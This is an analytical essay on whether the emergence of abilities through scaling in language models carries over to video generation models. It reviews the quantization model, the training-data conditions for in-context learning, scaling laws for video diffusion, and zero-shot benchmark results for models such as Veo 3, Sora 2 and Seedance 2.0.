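*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that pretraining loss falls smoothly, even if models gain skills abruptly, because the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. The paper assumes that knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

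The third assumption is about how often each quantum is useful. If k is its rank, from most to least common, the share of predictions that need it is

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that predictions have an average loss of b if the model lacks the quantum they need and a if it has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

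The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that still need something the model lacks. For large n it is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss above a follows a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and

L − a ∝ N^−α

For data, the model assumes that learning a quantum requires some minimum number of examples that use it. Rare quanta therefore need much larger datasets, and the exponent falls to α/(α + 1).

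Each jump gets smaller as the model grows because the remaining quanta are rarer. With α = 0.083, halving the part of the loss above a would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. In this account, an ability improves suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several that the model learns at about the same time, and gradually if it depends on many quanta of very different frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd or even number, and each subtask appeared less often than the one before it. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built its assumptions into the data.

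They then examined the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens of real text. For some tokens, the loss fell at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several. The researchers suggest that predicting the latter tokens depends on several quanta, but they concede that treating learning as gradual might be simpler. They also grouped tokens by how the smallest model processed them, and found recognisable skills such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The predicted exponent was 1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2, so the agreement is only weak support for the theory.

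They had only one run per size and worried that the sudden drops might be noise. They suggested repeating the runs to see whether the average fell smoothly or progress was really discrete. The later experiments with many seeds suggest that a single run can gain an ability suddenly, at an unpredictable point, even though the average over runs improves more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues saw the numbered-list skill, among others, appear abruptly.

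Other theorists have since modified the account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel instead of one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

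### Training data that produce in-context learning

Training does not favour in-context learning if memorising reduces a network's loss just as well. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated which training data favour in-context learning over memorising. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by an image for the model to label.

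Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the labelled examples, so the model could instead look up the answer in its context. To test in-context learning, the researchers used two characters that had never appeared in training and randomly labelled them 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%.

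As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models got better at learning from context and worse at memorising. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning also improved as the researchers raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which they reached by rotating and flipping the images. With more characters, each one appears less often and is harder to memorise. In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels or more varied drawings. None of these experiments showed a sharp threshold.

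Most of the models were good at either memorising or learning from context, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by skewing the training data, making each character's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α. When all characters were equally common (α = 0), the models learned from context but didn't memorise. When α was well above 1, they memorised the common characters and lost in-context learning. At α = 1, they did both, apparently because common characters were worth memorising and the many rare ones made context useful. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same distribution. The best value of α may differ in other training set-ups. Some models also lost in-context learning as training went on.

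The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than guessing on the new characters, even with the same data and number of parameters.

To study the variety of tasks rather than the variety of items, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each pairing a random input x with a noisy output y = w·x + ε, and the model had to predict the next output. The researchers used M different lists for training and then tested the model on new ones.

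A model can solve this in two ways. It can memorise the M training lists and average them, giving most weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ cᵢwᵢ, with cᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of list wᵢ on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible training loss but fails on lists unlike those in training. It is a form of task recognition. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out w from the examples:

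ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This method also works for new lists.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first method. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards the second. The threshold became visible when Raventós and colleagues added training data without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, more data didn't bring the models closer to ridge regression, and between about 1,000 and 16,384 tasks it moved them further away. With 32,768 or more, it brought them closer, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. More data therefore helped with new tasks only if the training data already covered enough different tasks.

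The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of the lists doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. For a smaller transformer it was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Making that transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more. In this range, enlarging the model without adding more varied data could therefore make it less likely to generalise. Widening the main model did not raise the threshold.

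### Which conditions are specific to text

None of these conditions requires words. Chan's team used images, and the regression tasks consisted only of numbers. Exact repetition also seems unnecessary, since varied drawings of the same character improved in-context learning. Induction heads need something to recur in a recognisable form, but it could be a shape or an event instead of a word.

Text naturally meets several of the conditions. A name that is rare in general may appear many times in one document, word frequencies have a long tail, and many words change meaning with context. Chan and colleagues expect other natural data to have similar properties, but video may not have them to the same degree. All these experiments also used ordered sequences and transformers that read only earlier positions, as language models do but many video models don't.

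The number of tasks is the hardest condition to apply to language and video models. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because each was a list of numbers, but they note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks. So nobody can say how far GPT-3's training data exceeded such a threshold, or how many hours of video would provide as much variety.

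## The argument from language models to video models

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a text-to-video model that could generate clips of up to a minute. It predicted that scaling up such models would lead to simulators of the physical world. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) compares Sora's design with that of language models, which gained general abilities by training on internet-scale data. Just as language models represent prose, code and mathematics all as tokens, Sora represents images and videos of any length or shape as patches, which are small blocks of compressed video covering neighbouring pixels and frames.

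### From "GPT-1" to "GPT-3.5"

In a talk, two of Sora's developers, Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, called it "the GPT-1 of video", a reference to OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*, they expected larger models to get better at complex physics, causality and consistency over time, much as scaling had made language models coherent.

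OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. It wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that simple behaviours such as object permanence (things still exist when out of sight) had emerged in the first Sora from more pretraining compute, and suggested that Sora 2 might be "the GPT‑3.5 moment for video". Unlike the original GPT-3, GPT-3.5 had been further trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is more about how useful the model is than about what scale alone produced. OpenAI described both pretraining and later training on video as "in their infancy compared to language". It closed the Sora product in April 2026.

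Google DeepMind made the explicit comparison with GPT-3 after testing its video model Veo 3 on visual tasks such as finding edges and solving mazes. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* reports that the team saw early signs of a "GPT-3 moment" for machine vision. In the team's paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that general language abilities came from training large generative models on web-scale data, and that "the exact same primitives" apply to video models. They found large improvements over Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. But the two models are successive products, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale rather than changes in data and method.

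Some developers also want to build world models, systems that simulate an environment consistently enough for other AI systems to learn in it. The Decoder links the Veo results to a prediction by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that video models could become world models, and to Genie 3, a DeepMind system that creates interactive environments in real time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the speakers discussed simulated copies of people that carry out tasks and report back. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model in which one part processes frames in chronological order, partly so that developers could later turn the model into a world model. An interactive simulation has to generate frames in order because it can't know the user's next action. The success of such simulations is therefore weak evidence about models that generate all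 the frames of a clip together.

### The evidence in the Sora report

OpenAI's evidence about scale was a single comparison of videos generated from the same inputs and random seeds at three levels of training compute. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* lists these as a base amount, 4 times as much and 32 times as much. Quality improved markedly with more compute. Factorial Funds concluded that the scaling recipe behind language models should work for video too.

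Three points are limited evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models across a 1,400-fold range of compute and reported their scores on dozens of benchmarks. It gave no scores for Sora and described the samples as taken "as training progresses", so they may show one model after more training instead of models of different sizes. The comparison is good evidence that more compute gives better-looking video, but it doesn't show an ability that was absent in smaller models.

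OpenAI described several of Sora's abilities as emergent. Scenes stayed consistent in three dimensions as the camera moved, and people and objects often persisted while hidden or off screen. Actions could leave lasting traces, such as brush strokes on a canvas or a bite in a burger. Sora could also generate video of the game Minecraft while controlling the player. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" because it had not built any knowledge of objects or three-dimensional space into the model.

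This rules out special-purpose design as the cause, but not the training data. OpenAI reported that more detailed captions improved overall video quality and that training on uncropped videos improved framing. OpenAI would have had to test smaller models trained on the same data to separate these effects from scale. It called the Minecraft example zero-shot because mentioning the game in the prompt was enough, but recordings of Minecraft are common online. If the training data included them, Sora was generating a familiar kind of video, which is less surprising than performing a new task.

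How the sample videos were selected also matters. OpenAI said on Sora's launch page that the videos there came from the model without modification. That rules out editing, but OpenAI could still have chosen the best of many attempts. The technical report had only a qualitative evaluation and left out details of the model, including its size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to base *Sora*, their review of the technology, on public reports and reverse engineering.

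OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong, that food didn't always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. But it did not publish success rates, so nobody outside the company could tell how common these failures were or measure how quickly they became rarer with scale.

### The steps of the argument

The developers' statements add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

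1. Language models and video models are both large generative models trained on data from the web.
2. In both, loss falls predictably with scale.
3. In language models, falling loss brought abilities that nobody had specifically trained.
4. Falling loss will therefore bring such abilities in video models.

The third premise is true of GPT-3, though some tasks never improved and the training data affected which abilities appeared and when. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because it also depends on video training resembling text training in whatever respect produced the abilities, and researchers only partly understand what that was. The experiments on small transformers suggest it was the data, especially items that recur within a context and a large variety of tasks. If so, what the two kinds of data contain matters more than a shared architecture.

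### How training on video differs from training on text

A language model predicts text, so it learns to produce both instructions and the responses that follow them. For a video model, text is only an input. Ge and colleagues calculate the loss on visual tokens alone and process the prompt with a separate language network whose weights stay fixed. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation from Luma AI, uses a language network with 4 billion parameters, twice the size of its largest image model. Its figures for model size and compute leave out this network.

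Commercial systems can include a second language model that rewrites the user's prompt. OpenAI used GPT to expand short prompts before passing them to Sora, and the public interface to Veo rewrites prompts in a similar way. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter probably solved some of their tasks, such as Sudoku, although they checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve several others. So when a video system carries out an unfamiliar instruction, the scale of a language model may be part of the reason.

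Task descriptions are probably also rarer in video data. Web pages often contain a description of a task followed by the completed task, which is how OpenAI's researchers expected GPT-2 to learn translation. To train Sora, OpenAI had another model write a detailed description of every video, but describing what is visible isn't the same as setting a problem and showing its solution. Some videos contain tutorials and experiments, but a clip of a few seconds may include only one step. This may be why prompts for video models often describe the finished video. For example, the prompt for Veo's mazes describes a red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on the green circle.

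Another difference is that text is discrete. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, predicted that generating pixels would fail as a way to model the world. A language model can handle uncertainty by spreading probability over a finite vocabulary, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list. A network trained to predict a single next frame with the smallest squared error would blur the possible frames together.

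Diffusion models avoid much of this problem by working in steps. When the input is pure noise, the best prediction is still an average over the training videos that fit the prompt. As the noise clears, the input contains more information and the prediction can settle on one outcome. Different starting noise leads to different videos. LeCun's objection points to a real difference between the two kinds of loss, but it doesn't show that video generation must fail.

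Video is also highly repetitive, with much of each frame repeating the one before it. In Ge and colleagues' model, a five-second clip of 448 by 288 pixels becomes 21 latent frames of 504 tokens each, or 10,584 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-3 could take as input. At this rate, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would correspond to about 40,000 hours of video.

Visual tokens can be much less informative than text tokens. Chickering and colleagues found that image models trained most efficiently with about 200 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 for language models. The figure rose from about 165 for images 256 pixels wide to about 247 at 768 pixels, which they had expected because each patch of a larger image contains less information. A video model trained on as many tokens as a language model has therefore probably seen less variety.

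The clips are also short. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, trained on 17 frames at a time, Ge's team used clips of about five seconds, and Veo generated eight seconds in DeepMind's tests. Sora's one-minute videos were unusually long. Short clips leave less room than a long document for rare items to recur. The most common kind of repetition in them is an object that looks almost the same in the next frame, which a model can handle by copying. Developers also often include still images in the training data, as OpenAI did for Sora, and these show no change over time.

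Finally, many video models don't learn to continue a sequence the way language models do. Wiedemer's team describes the shared objective as "text/video continuation". But in Ge's training, all the tokens of a clip have the same level of noise, so the model never has to denoise later frames using clean earlier ones. Sora can extend a video backward as well as forward, so it isn't tied to one direction in time. Veo's task in DeepMind's tests was closer to continuation, because it was given an image as the first frame.

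These differences leave the first premise true but fairly weak, because they affect the same properties of data that seemed to encourage in-context learning in small transformers. They don't prove that video models can't gain general abilities, and video has information that text lacks, such as how objects move and look from different sides.

### Scaling laws for video and image diffusion

The second premise has much better support. Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, fitted a formula for loss to four video models with 17 to 260 million parameters:

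L(T, N) = (T₀/T)^0.292 + (N₀/N)^0.319 + 0.486

T is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and T₀ and N₀ are fitted constants. The formula has essentially the same form as Hoffmann's for language models, and 0.486 is the part of the loss that increasing scale cannot remove.

They then tested the formula on larger runs. Its prediction was off by 0.03% for a model with 1.07 billion parameters, about four times the size of the largest model used to fit it. For a 720-million-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, the error was 0.15%. The runs used to find the best training settings covered only 2 to 12 billion tokens.

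These results required careful tuning. The researchers found video models more sensitive than language models to the learning rate and batch size. When they fixed both settings for all models, two methods of estimating how the best model size grows with compute gave exponents of 0.52 and 0.36. With tuned settings, the estimates were closer together, at 0.41 and 0.43.

Ge and colleagues provide a newer law for video, fitted to 30 runs on clips of about five seconds:

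L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

D is the number of visual tokens, and N counts only the parameters active for each token. The median error on runs left out of the fit was 0.49%. For a model with a billion active parameters and 10 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.149. With ten times as many of each, and so a hundred times the compute, it gives 0.135.

The table compares these studies with work on images. Chickering's team compares its results with Liang and colleagues' earlier *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024), which extrapolated from small runs to 10^21 FLOP. The last column gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C.

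| Study | Data | Compute used for the fit (FLOP) | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Video, 17 frames | 3 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Ge and colleagues | Video, about 5 seconds | 1.8 × 10^17 to 9.5 × 10^20 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 8.6 × 10^16 to 2.2 × 10^21 | 0.48–0.52 |
| Chickering and colleagues | Images | 10^19 to 10^22 | about 0.50 |
| Liang and colleagues | Images | below 10^19 | 0.57 |

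All these studies found that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they disagree about how to use extra compute. With a hundred times the budget, the best video model would be about 7 times larger under Yin's measured exponent of 0.41, and about 13 times larger under an exponent of 0.55. Ge's team regards its own video exponent as uncertain, and one of its three estimates has an 80% interval from 0.47 to 0.80. Early scaling laws for language models disagreed in similar ways, but loss still fell as predicted.

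Small percentage errors can also be misleading, because much of the loss may be impossible to remove. In a version of the experiment with single images, Yin and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.6414 and measured 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. They estimated that a loss of 0.6183 would always remain. The predicted loss was 0.0231 above this floor and the measured loss only 0.0157, so the formula overestimated the removable part by about 47%.

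The floor can be hard to estimate. Chickering and colleagues fitted the loss of their best models as L = A/C^α + β, where C is compute and β is the floor. Fitting all six model sizes gave a β of 0.387 and an α of 0.037. Leaving out the smallest model lowered β to 0.005 and α to 0.014. Both fits give a loss of about 0.60 at 10^22 FLOP, and they still nearly agree at a thousand times as much compute, with 0.55 and 0.54. But the first fit implies that more compute could remove about a third of the loss at 10^22 FLOP, while the second implies that it could remove almost all of it. A law can therefore forecast the loss of the next few models well without showing how far the loss can eventually fall.

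Loss depends on architecture as well as compute. Ge's team trained several 2-billion-parameter models with different architectures on the same data. The team's own architecture reached a loss of 0.149 with 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while one based on the Wan 2.1 video model needed nearly seven times as much compute to reach the same loss.

The largest compute budget in these video fits is less than 1/300 of GPT-3's. Commercial models are much larger than the ones tested, and Meta's Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues caution that their law may not apply to larger models or higher resolutions. But the first scaling laws for language models also came from small models, and GPT-3 followed them closely. It would be surprising if video loss stopped falling just beyond the range of these experiments.

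### From lower loss to new abilities

Predictable loss doesn't establish the argument's conclusion, because GPT-3 mattered for what it could do at a given loss. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for MMLU doesn't transfer to video. Even video models from different teams have losses on different scales, since the floors of 0.486 and 0.124 in the two video scaling laws come from different compression networks and training set-ups.

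A video model's loss also combines predictions at many noise levels. Chickering and colleagues found that their image models had the most room to improve at intermediate levels, and that loss fell at different rates at different levels. A video model might therefore lower its total loss by improving at texture without getting better at predicting which event should come next. Yin's team used loss alone to compare video models because there was no standard measure of video quality, but the cube experiments by Guo and colleagues show that loss can be a poor guide to accuracy.

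The developers' case is stronger than it looks from the Sora report alone. Brooks and Peebles called Sora the GPT-1 of video, which places it at a stage when language models had shown little general ability. A sceptic who extrapolated from GPT-2's poor translations would have underestimated GPT-3, so Sora's failures with glass or food in 2024 don't refute the developers' prediction. However, the comparison gives no date, size or test at which a lack of progress would count against it.

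There is also evidence that visual generators learn more than their training objective directly requires. Chickering's team trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their image models, which they left unchanged, to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose predictably with the compute used to train the image models, although nobody had trained those models to classify anything. The image models had evidently learned about the objects, but extracting that knowledge took a classifier trained on labelled examples, whereas a prompt was enough to draw out GPT-3's abilities.

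## Tasks that video models solve from an instruction alone

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo models in a direct counterpart to GPT-3's zero-shot setting. They gave the models a starting image and a written instruction, with no fine-tuning or worked examples. The image became the first frame of an eight-second video in which the model had to carry out the instruction. The team generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that it judged by eye and seven that it measured.

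### The Veo 3 experiments

For each of the 62 qualitative tasks, the researchers generated 12 videos with Veo 3 and counted the successes themselves. The model sharpened a blurred photograph every time, turned a picture into an outline of its edges 11 times and completed a small Sudoku eight times. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once. The team took even one success in 12 as a sign that the model has an ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable.

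The rate also depends on what counts as success. When asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, Veo 3 showed the person using a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of those 11. The paper also reports that Veo 3 could not tie two ropes together, fold a T-shirt, find a word in a grid of letters or fit a jigsaw piece. In another failure, a falling glass landed unbroken and then righted itself.

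The seven quantitative tasks compared Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2, usually with ten videos per image:

- **Mazes.** A red circle had to reach a green one, and a program rejected any video in which it crossed a wall. Veo 2 solved 14% of 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, and Veo 3 solved 78%.
- **Edge detection.** On 50 photographs, Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 with ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Some of its "errors" were real edges, such as tyre treads, that the human annotators hadn't traced.
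- **Segmentation.** The model had to cover each object in a flat colour. On 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects, the average overlap with the true outlines was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, reached 0.73.
- **Object extraction.** The model had to line up between one and nine animals on a white background. Veo 3 produced the right number in up to 93% of cases with ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.
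- **Image editing.** Three people rated the edits. Veo 3 preserved details and textures well but often added unwanted movement.
- **Symmetry.** The model had to complete the mirror image of a pattern on a grid, with every cell right. Veo 3 beat both Veo 2 and Nano Banana by a large margin.
- **Analogies.** Given one object before and after a change, the model had to apply the same change to another object.

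The models failed most clearly on analogies. An AI judge matched each answer to one of three options, so guessing would score 33%. Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but both Veo 2 and Veo 3 scored below 33% on reflections and rotations. Veo 2 tended to copy the object unchanged, while Veo 3 tended to turn or flip it the wrong way. Taking the most common of ten answers lowered these scores, as one would expect if the model tends to give a particular wrong answer.

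### What ten attempts do to a score

The maze figures are pass@10 scores, which give credit if any of ten attempts succeeds. If all mazes are equally hard and a model solves one with probability p per attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and therefore

p = 1 − (1 − pass@10)^(1/10)

On this assumption, Veo 2's 14% corresponds to a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt, and Veo 3's 78% to about 14%. The gap between the models shrinks from 64 percentage points to about 12.5, but the ratio between their success rates grows from under 6 to about 9. Veo 3 is much better than Veo 2 by either measure, but it would still fail about six out of seven attempts.

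However, mazes of the same size vary in difficulty, and any variation raises the single-attempt rate that fits a given pass@10 score. At the extreme, Veo 3 might solve 78% of the mazes every time and the rest never, so its single-attempt rate would also be 78%. The pass@10 scores alone therefore put Veo 3's single-attempt rate between 14% and 78%, and Veo 2's between 1.5% and 14%.

Wiedemer and colleagues plot the single-attempt results for these mazes but don't give the numbers. For a different maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, they report that Veo 3 succeeded in 2 of 12 videos (17%). In *MMGR* (2025), Veo 3's overall scores on other mazes were between 38.7% and 51.5%. Both results fall within the range and suggest that Veo 3's single-attempt rate varies a lot with the maze.

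A model that lined up a random number of animals, from one to nine, would be right 11% of the time with one attempt and at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time. Veo 3's 93% with ten attempts is 24 percentage points above that, a much smaller lead than it appears from the raw score.

The segmentation score also favors Veo because it uses the best frame from any of the ten videos. Each eight-second video has 192 frames at 24 frames per second, so the researchers could choose from 1,920 frames per photograph, and they used the correct answer to pick the best one. They acknowledge that a user would not know which frame is best, and they also report results for the last frame. Those results may understate Veo's ability because it often keeps changing the scene after finishing a task.

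The team notes that scores kept rising up to ten attempts with no sign of levelling off, and argues that methods for selecting among attempts could make video models much stronger. This is plausible for mazes, where a simple program can check each path. Selection is harder for segmentation, where checking an answer is about as difficult as producing one, and voting would not fix the reflections and rotations.

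### Whether scale explains the improvement

The gap between Veo 2 and Veo 3 shows fast progress, which is useful for forecasting the next model, but it can't show that solving mazes is an emergent ability. Google has not disclosed the size of either model. Veo 2 also solved some of the mazes, so the ability already existed before Veo 3, even if Veo 3 is much larger.

A model can also solve rectangular mazes without generating video. Nano Banana, which draws the whole path in a single image, matched or beat Veo 3 on them, though its test was slightly easier because the researchers ignored small gaps in the path. Nano Banana solved none of the irregular mazes, while Veo 3 solved some. This is better evidence that video helps, but it comes from only ten layouts, because the team made its 40 irregular mazes by flipping and rotating ten drawings.

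It is also unclear how new the tasks were to Veo 3. Wiedemer and colleagues note that, apart from removing noise, none of the perception tasks was an explicit training goal. The training videos may still have contained examples. Segmentation scores were higher when the prompt asked for a green background (0.74) than a white one (0.66), and the researchers suspect this is because green-screen videos are common. Recordings of people solving mazes and Sudokus are common too. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training text for their arithmetic problems, but the Veo study reports no similar search.

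### The language model that rewrites the prompt

A language model rewrites the prompts sent to Veo's public interface, so that model, rather than Veo, may have solved tasks such as the Sudoku. To check this, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google language model of the time, images of the mazes, the symmetry patterns and a robot-navigation task. It could not reliably solve them.

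This check is useful but incomplete. When the researchers gave Gemini the mazes as text, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones but not on the 9×9 ones, so at least part of Gemini's difficulty was in reading the picture. A rewriter could also help without knowing the full answer, such as by turning a vague request into a precise description of the movement. A cleaner test would compare the same video model with and without the rewriter.

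In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that described the intended solution as explicitly as possible. These prompts improved some models' scores, especially those of commercial systems, but the gains were limited, and models often failed to show the full solution even when the prompt contained it. This suggests that video models don't fail only because they can't work out the answer, though the researchers note that some solutions, such as precise movements, are hard to put into words.

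*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that rewrites prompts for video models. With a rewriter rewarded only for the right format, the open model Wan 2.2 scored 40.3 on a reasoning benchmark. It scored 44.5 when the rewriter was also rewarded for correct solutions and for faithfulness to the request and the image. A language model can therefore add a few points to a video model's score. This gain doesn't suggest that it could account for most of what Veo 3 did, because the video model still has to draw the solution, which is hard even with a correct plan.

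### Sensitivity to wording

The Veo team tried ten phrasings of the same request for the symmetry task. Depending on the phrasing, Veo 3 perfectly completed 8% to 48% of patterns such as letters and hearts on the first attempt, and 4% to 68% of random patterns. The best prompt was an instruction to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis without altering the existing half. The worst prompt for random patterns was a request for a smooth, realistic animation that completed the picture.

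The choice of score also affects which prompt looks best. On random patterns, the prompt with the most perfect answers left an average of 7.0 cells wrong. A version that also asked for a static camera produced slightly fewer perfect answers (65%) but left an average of only 3.5 cells wrong. There were 25 patterns of each kind, so small differences between prompts mean little, but differences of 40 and 64 points are far too large to be noise.

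Wiedemer and colleagues reply that their results are a lower bound. A maze could appear as a black-and-white grid, a video game or an apartment seen from above, and a model that fails on one version might succeed on another. Some evidence supports this. When He's team redrew realistic scenes as line art, the ranking of the models changed, and open models were especially sensitive to the new style.

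The reply is a reason not to read too much into a single failure, but it applies equally to Veo 2. The study of wording tested only one model, so nobody knows how much of the gap between Veo 2 and Veo 3 comes from prompts that happened to suit Veo 3. The reply also makes "ability" hard to define. If a user has to try many phrasings to find one that works, and can recognise it only by already knowing the answer, the model has a skill that is difficult to use.

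Wiedemer and colleagues also point out that GPT-3 scored well below specialised systems on many tasks, yet general language models replaced most of those systems anyway. This fairly answers the complaint that Veo 3 is worse than a dedicated edge detector. But the case for GPT-3 also rested on eight models trained on the same data, whose scores mostly rose with size. The team's original abstract said that video models "are on a path" to becoming general-purpose vision models, but they changed this to "may be on a path" in the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

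### Less favourable results from late 2025

A month after the Veo study, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached a more negative conclusion about the same model. They divided reasoning into 12 categories, including physics, geometry, rotation, counting, charts and medical images. Five PhD-level experts chose cases, mostly from existing benchmarks, and wrote prompts that fixed the camera and described what could change without hinting at the answer. Veo 3 generated six videos per prompt. The researchers rated its performance on each case as good, moderate or bad and recorded how many of the six videos succeeded. Cases rated bad always scored zero.

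Veo 3 could find a handbag or a dog in a scene if it stood out, but not a tiny object, even when the prompt gave its position. It could trace a short path with few branches, but on long routes with many branches it took wrong turns, and sometimes the path broke off. When it folded flat patterns into solids, the faces often failed to meet or passed through each other. The researchers turned their cases into a benchmark, MME-CoF, and also ran Sora 2, Kling and Seedance on it. Different models did well in different categories, but most did poorly overall. The study concludes that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they might be useful alongside other models.

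The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both found occasional success on short spatial tasks and frequent failure on long or abstract ones. Wiedemer's team tested whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues tested whether it was reliable. Success was also less likely on MME-CoF because many of its tasks came from benchmarks designed for models that answer in words. Reading a chart, for example, is an unusual task for a video generator, and failure at it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts movement.

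Results for a single task can also conflict. In *MMGR*, Veo 3 was far better at mazes than Sora 2, which scored between 2.5% and 10%. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) found the opposite. An AI judge scored how well each model obeyed the rules of basic mazes, giving 3.9 to Sora 2 and 2.5 to the stronger version of Veo 3.1. Sora 2 was also better at keeping the maze unchanged, scoring 96.5 to Veo's 80.5. The two tests used different mazes, scores and versions of Veo, so how well either model solves mazes depends on the test.

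The *MMGR* results also show why a test has to check the route as well as whether it reaches the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator reached the goal in 72.5% to 90% of mazes but scored close to zero overall, because its drawings broke the structure of the maze.

### Where the best models stand at the end of 2026

Three large tests from the summer of 2026 cover the newer models. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 kinds of computer-generated puzzles, with a program to score each kind. He and colleagues used 27 tasks with realistic pictures, such as untying a knot or driving cars through a maze. *Apple-π* (2026) used 400 scenes from classical mechanics. The table converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

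| Model | *VBVR-Pro* | *VGI-Bench* | *Apple-π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 49.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 39.2 | 44.0 | not tested |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | not tested | 36.7 | not tested |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 30.9 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba, open) | 18.2 | 21.6 | 26.7 |

Seedance 2.0 has the highest score in the table on all three tests, with about half the available marks. Models scored on more than one test rank in the same order on each, even though the tasks and scoring methods differ. That makes it more likely that the tests measure something general about the models. Some open models scored higher on *VBVR-Pro*, up to 67.0 for a version of Wan 2.2, but only after researchers had trained them on similar puzzles, so these are not zero-shot results.

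Seedance doesn't lead on every benchmark. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, it scores almost the same as Veo 3.1 on another benchmark, 3.52 against 3.55. Seedance does lead on the science questions of *Sci-VBench* (2026), where human raters gave it an average of 2.94, compared with 2.79 for the faster version of Veo 3.1 and 2.68 for Sora 2.

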